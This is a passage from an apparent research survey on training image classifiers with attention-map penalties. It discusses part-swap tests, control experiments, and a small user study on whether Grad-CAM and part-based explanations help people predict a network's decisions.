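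The result also depends on what replaces the part. In one of the part-based classifiers that Tomczyk and colleagues tested, 66% of a part's evidence remained when they filled the part with the average colour and 108% when they blurred it. Realistic replacements avoid some of these problems. To test their own classifier, which processes each part in isolation, they replaced parts with the same parts of animals or objects from other classes. On the detailed recognition tasks, the evidence from the new part supported its own class in 57 to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. The evidence from the other parts hardly changed.

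The tests with permuted tags and swapped backgrounds show more directly than any map what a penalised network depends on, but someone has to know in advance what to change.

### Why the controls with wrong beliefs disagree

Irrelevant regions worked as well as human-chosen ones for HINT, while random masks left two of the three chest X-ray classifiers dependent on the tags. The results probably differ mainly because the two tests require different changes in the network. A network improves on VQA-CP if it relies less on the common training answers, and almost any disturbance can cause that. A chest classifier improves on permuted tags only if it stops using the tags, and a penalty elsewhere in the image needn't have that effect.

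CAMAL's tests contained no known spurious signal, unlike the Waterbirds tests, so a target in the wrong place did little harm. The same may be true of the iris images. Cells at the edge of a deep layer's map can also respond to the middle of the image, so a network can match a meaningless target and still use the iris.

Random masks can also work by accident, because they sometimes cover the tags and may weaken activations in general. This seems to have been enough for VGG-16. Such accidents are less likely with BLOCK-EM, because it penalises only 20 features and its developers had already checked that changing those features changes the model's answers. Researchers rarely check beliefs about images this way before training.

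These controls test whether the content of a belief improves the answers. A correct belief can be essential for accuracy while the trained map still gives a poor account of the network, as the two-patch example shows, so testing the map also requires a deletion or swap test.

### What people can do with the maps

The survey by Zhang and colleagues defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms that a human understands. By this definition, a heatmap is only part of an explanation, because the viewer has to complete it with a sentence such as "the model chose this class because it focused on the head". If training has moved the map to where the viewer expected it, the viewer will probably supply the explanation they already believed. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) argues that the value of a CAM at one pixel is hard to explain even to experts,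 since it is an internal quantity on a scale that changes from image to image.

HINT's participants judged only how reasonable the maps looked. A better test is to have people predict the network's answers, including its wrong ones.

Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study of this kind with 33 participants, using bird species classifiers trained without map penalties. Participants saw an explanation, chose the true species from four candidates and predicted the network's decision. They predicted the decision correctly 38.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 51.5% with the isolated parts. Two other part-based methods reached 46.5% and 33.3%. With one of these two methods, participants were more confident when they picked the wrong species than when they picked the right one.

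The study is small. The four prediction rates all correspond to whole numbers of correct predictions out of 99, so each method probably had 99 predictions, and Grad-CAM and the isolated parts differ by 13. The only significant difference the paper reports is between the isolated parts and the weakest method. The part-based methods also use their own classifiers, and some classifiers may be easier to predict than others. Still, people predicted correctly 38.4% of the time with ordinary Grad-CAM maps, which suggests that these maps leave people far from knowing what a network will do.

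To study map penalties, researchers could train the same architecture with and without the penalty, then ask participants to predict each network's answers, showing them the pictures either with or without the maps. If the maps help, people should predict each network's answers better with them. The pictures should include misleading backgrounds, because when a network is nearly always right, people can easily predict its answers without a map.

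CAMAL's maps would probably do badly here, because a map that fills the whole dog looks the same whether the network predicts "beagle" or "basset hound". The study could also have participants find a fault and correct it, for example by drawing a new mask, and then test whether the retrained network improves.

### The case for penalties without explanations

A defender of map penalties can reply that making models easier to understand was never the main goal. A hospital that knows about the tags on its X-rays wants a classifier that ignores them, and TAP produces one in most of the experiments. The permuted-tag test shows this without anyone looking at a map. People also understand the network better after the test, because they know one specific thing it doesn't use.

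This is a good argument for the penalties, at least when people know the spurious signal and can build a test that changes it. It does not support claims that the trained maps explain the network. Other methods block the signal before it enters the network. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) use one stage to find the relevant regions in the full picture and pass only those regions to a second stage. They report much better robustness to spurious signals and new backgrounds. The second stage can't copy information from pixels it never receives, which is a stronger guarantee than a clean map. The drawback is that the system has to find the regions for every new picture, whereas a penalised network needs masks only during training.

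A narrow penalty is better if people also want to use the maps to look for other faults. TAP constrains the map only in a small corner of each X-ray, so the rest can still show a spurious signal that nobody anticipated. CAMAL sets a target for every cell, including those where such a signal would have shown up.
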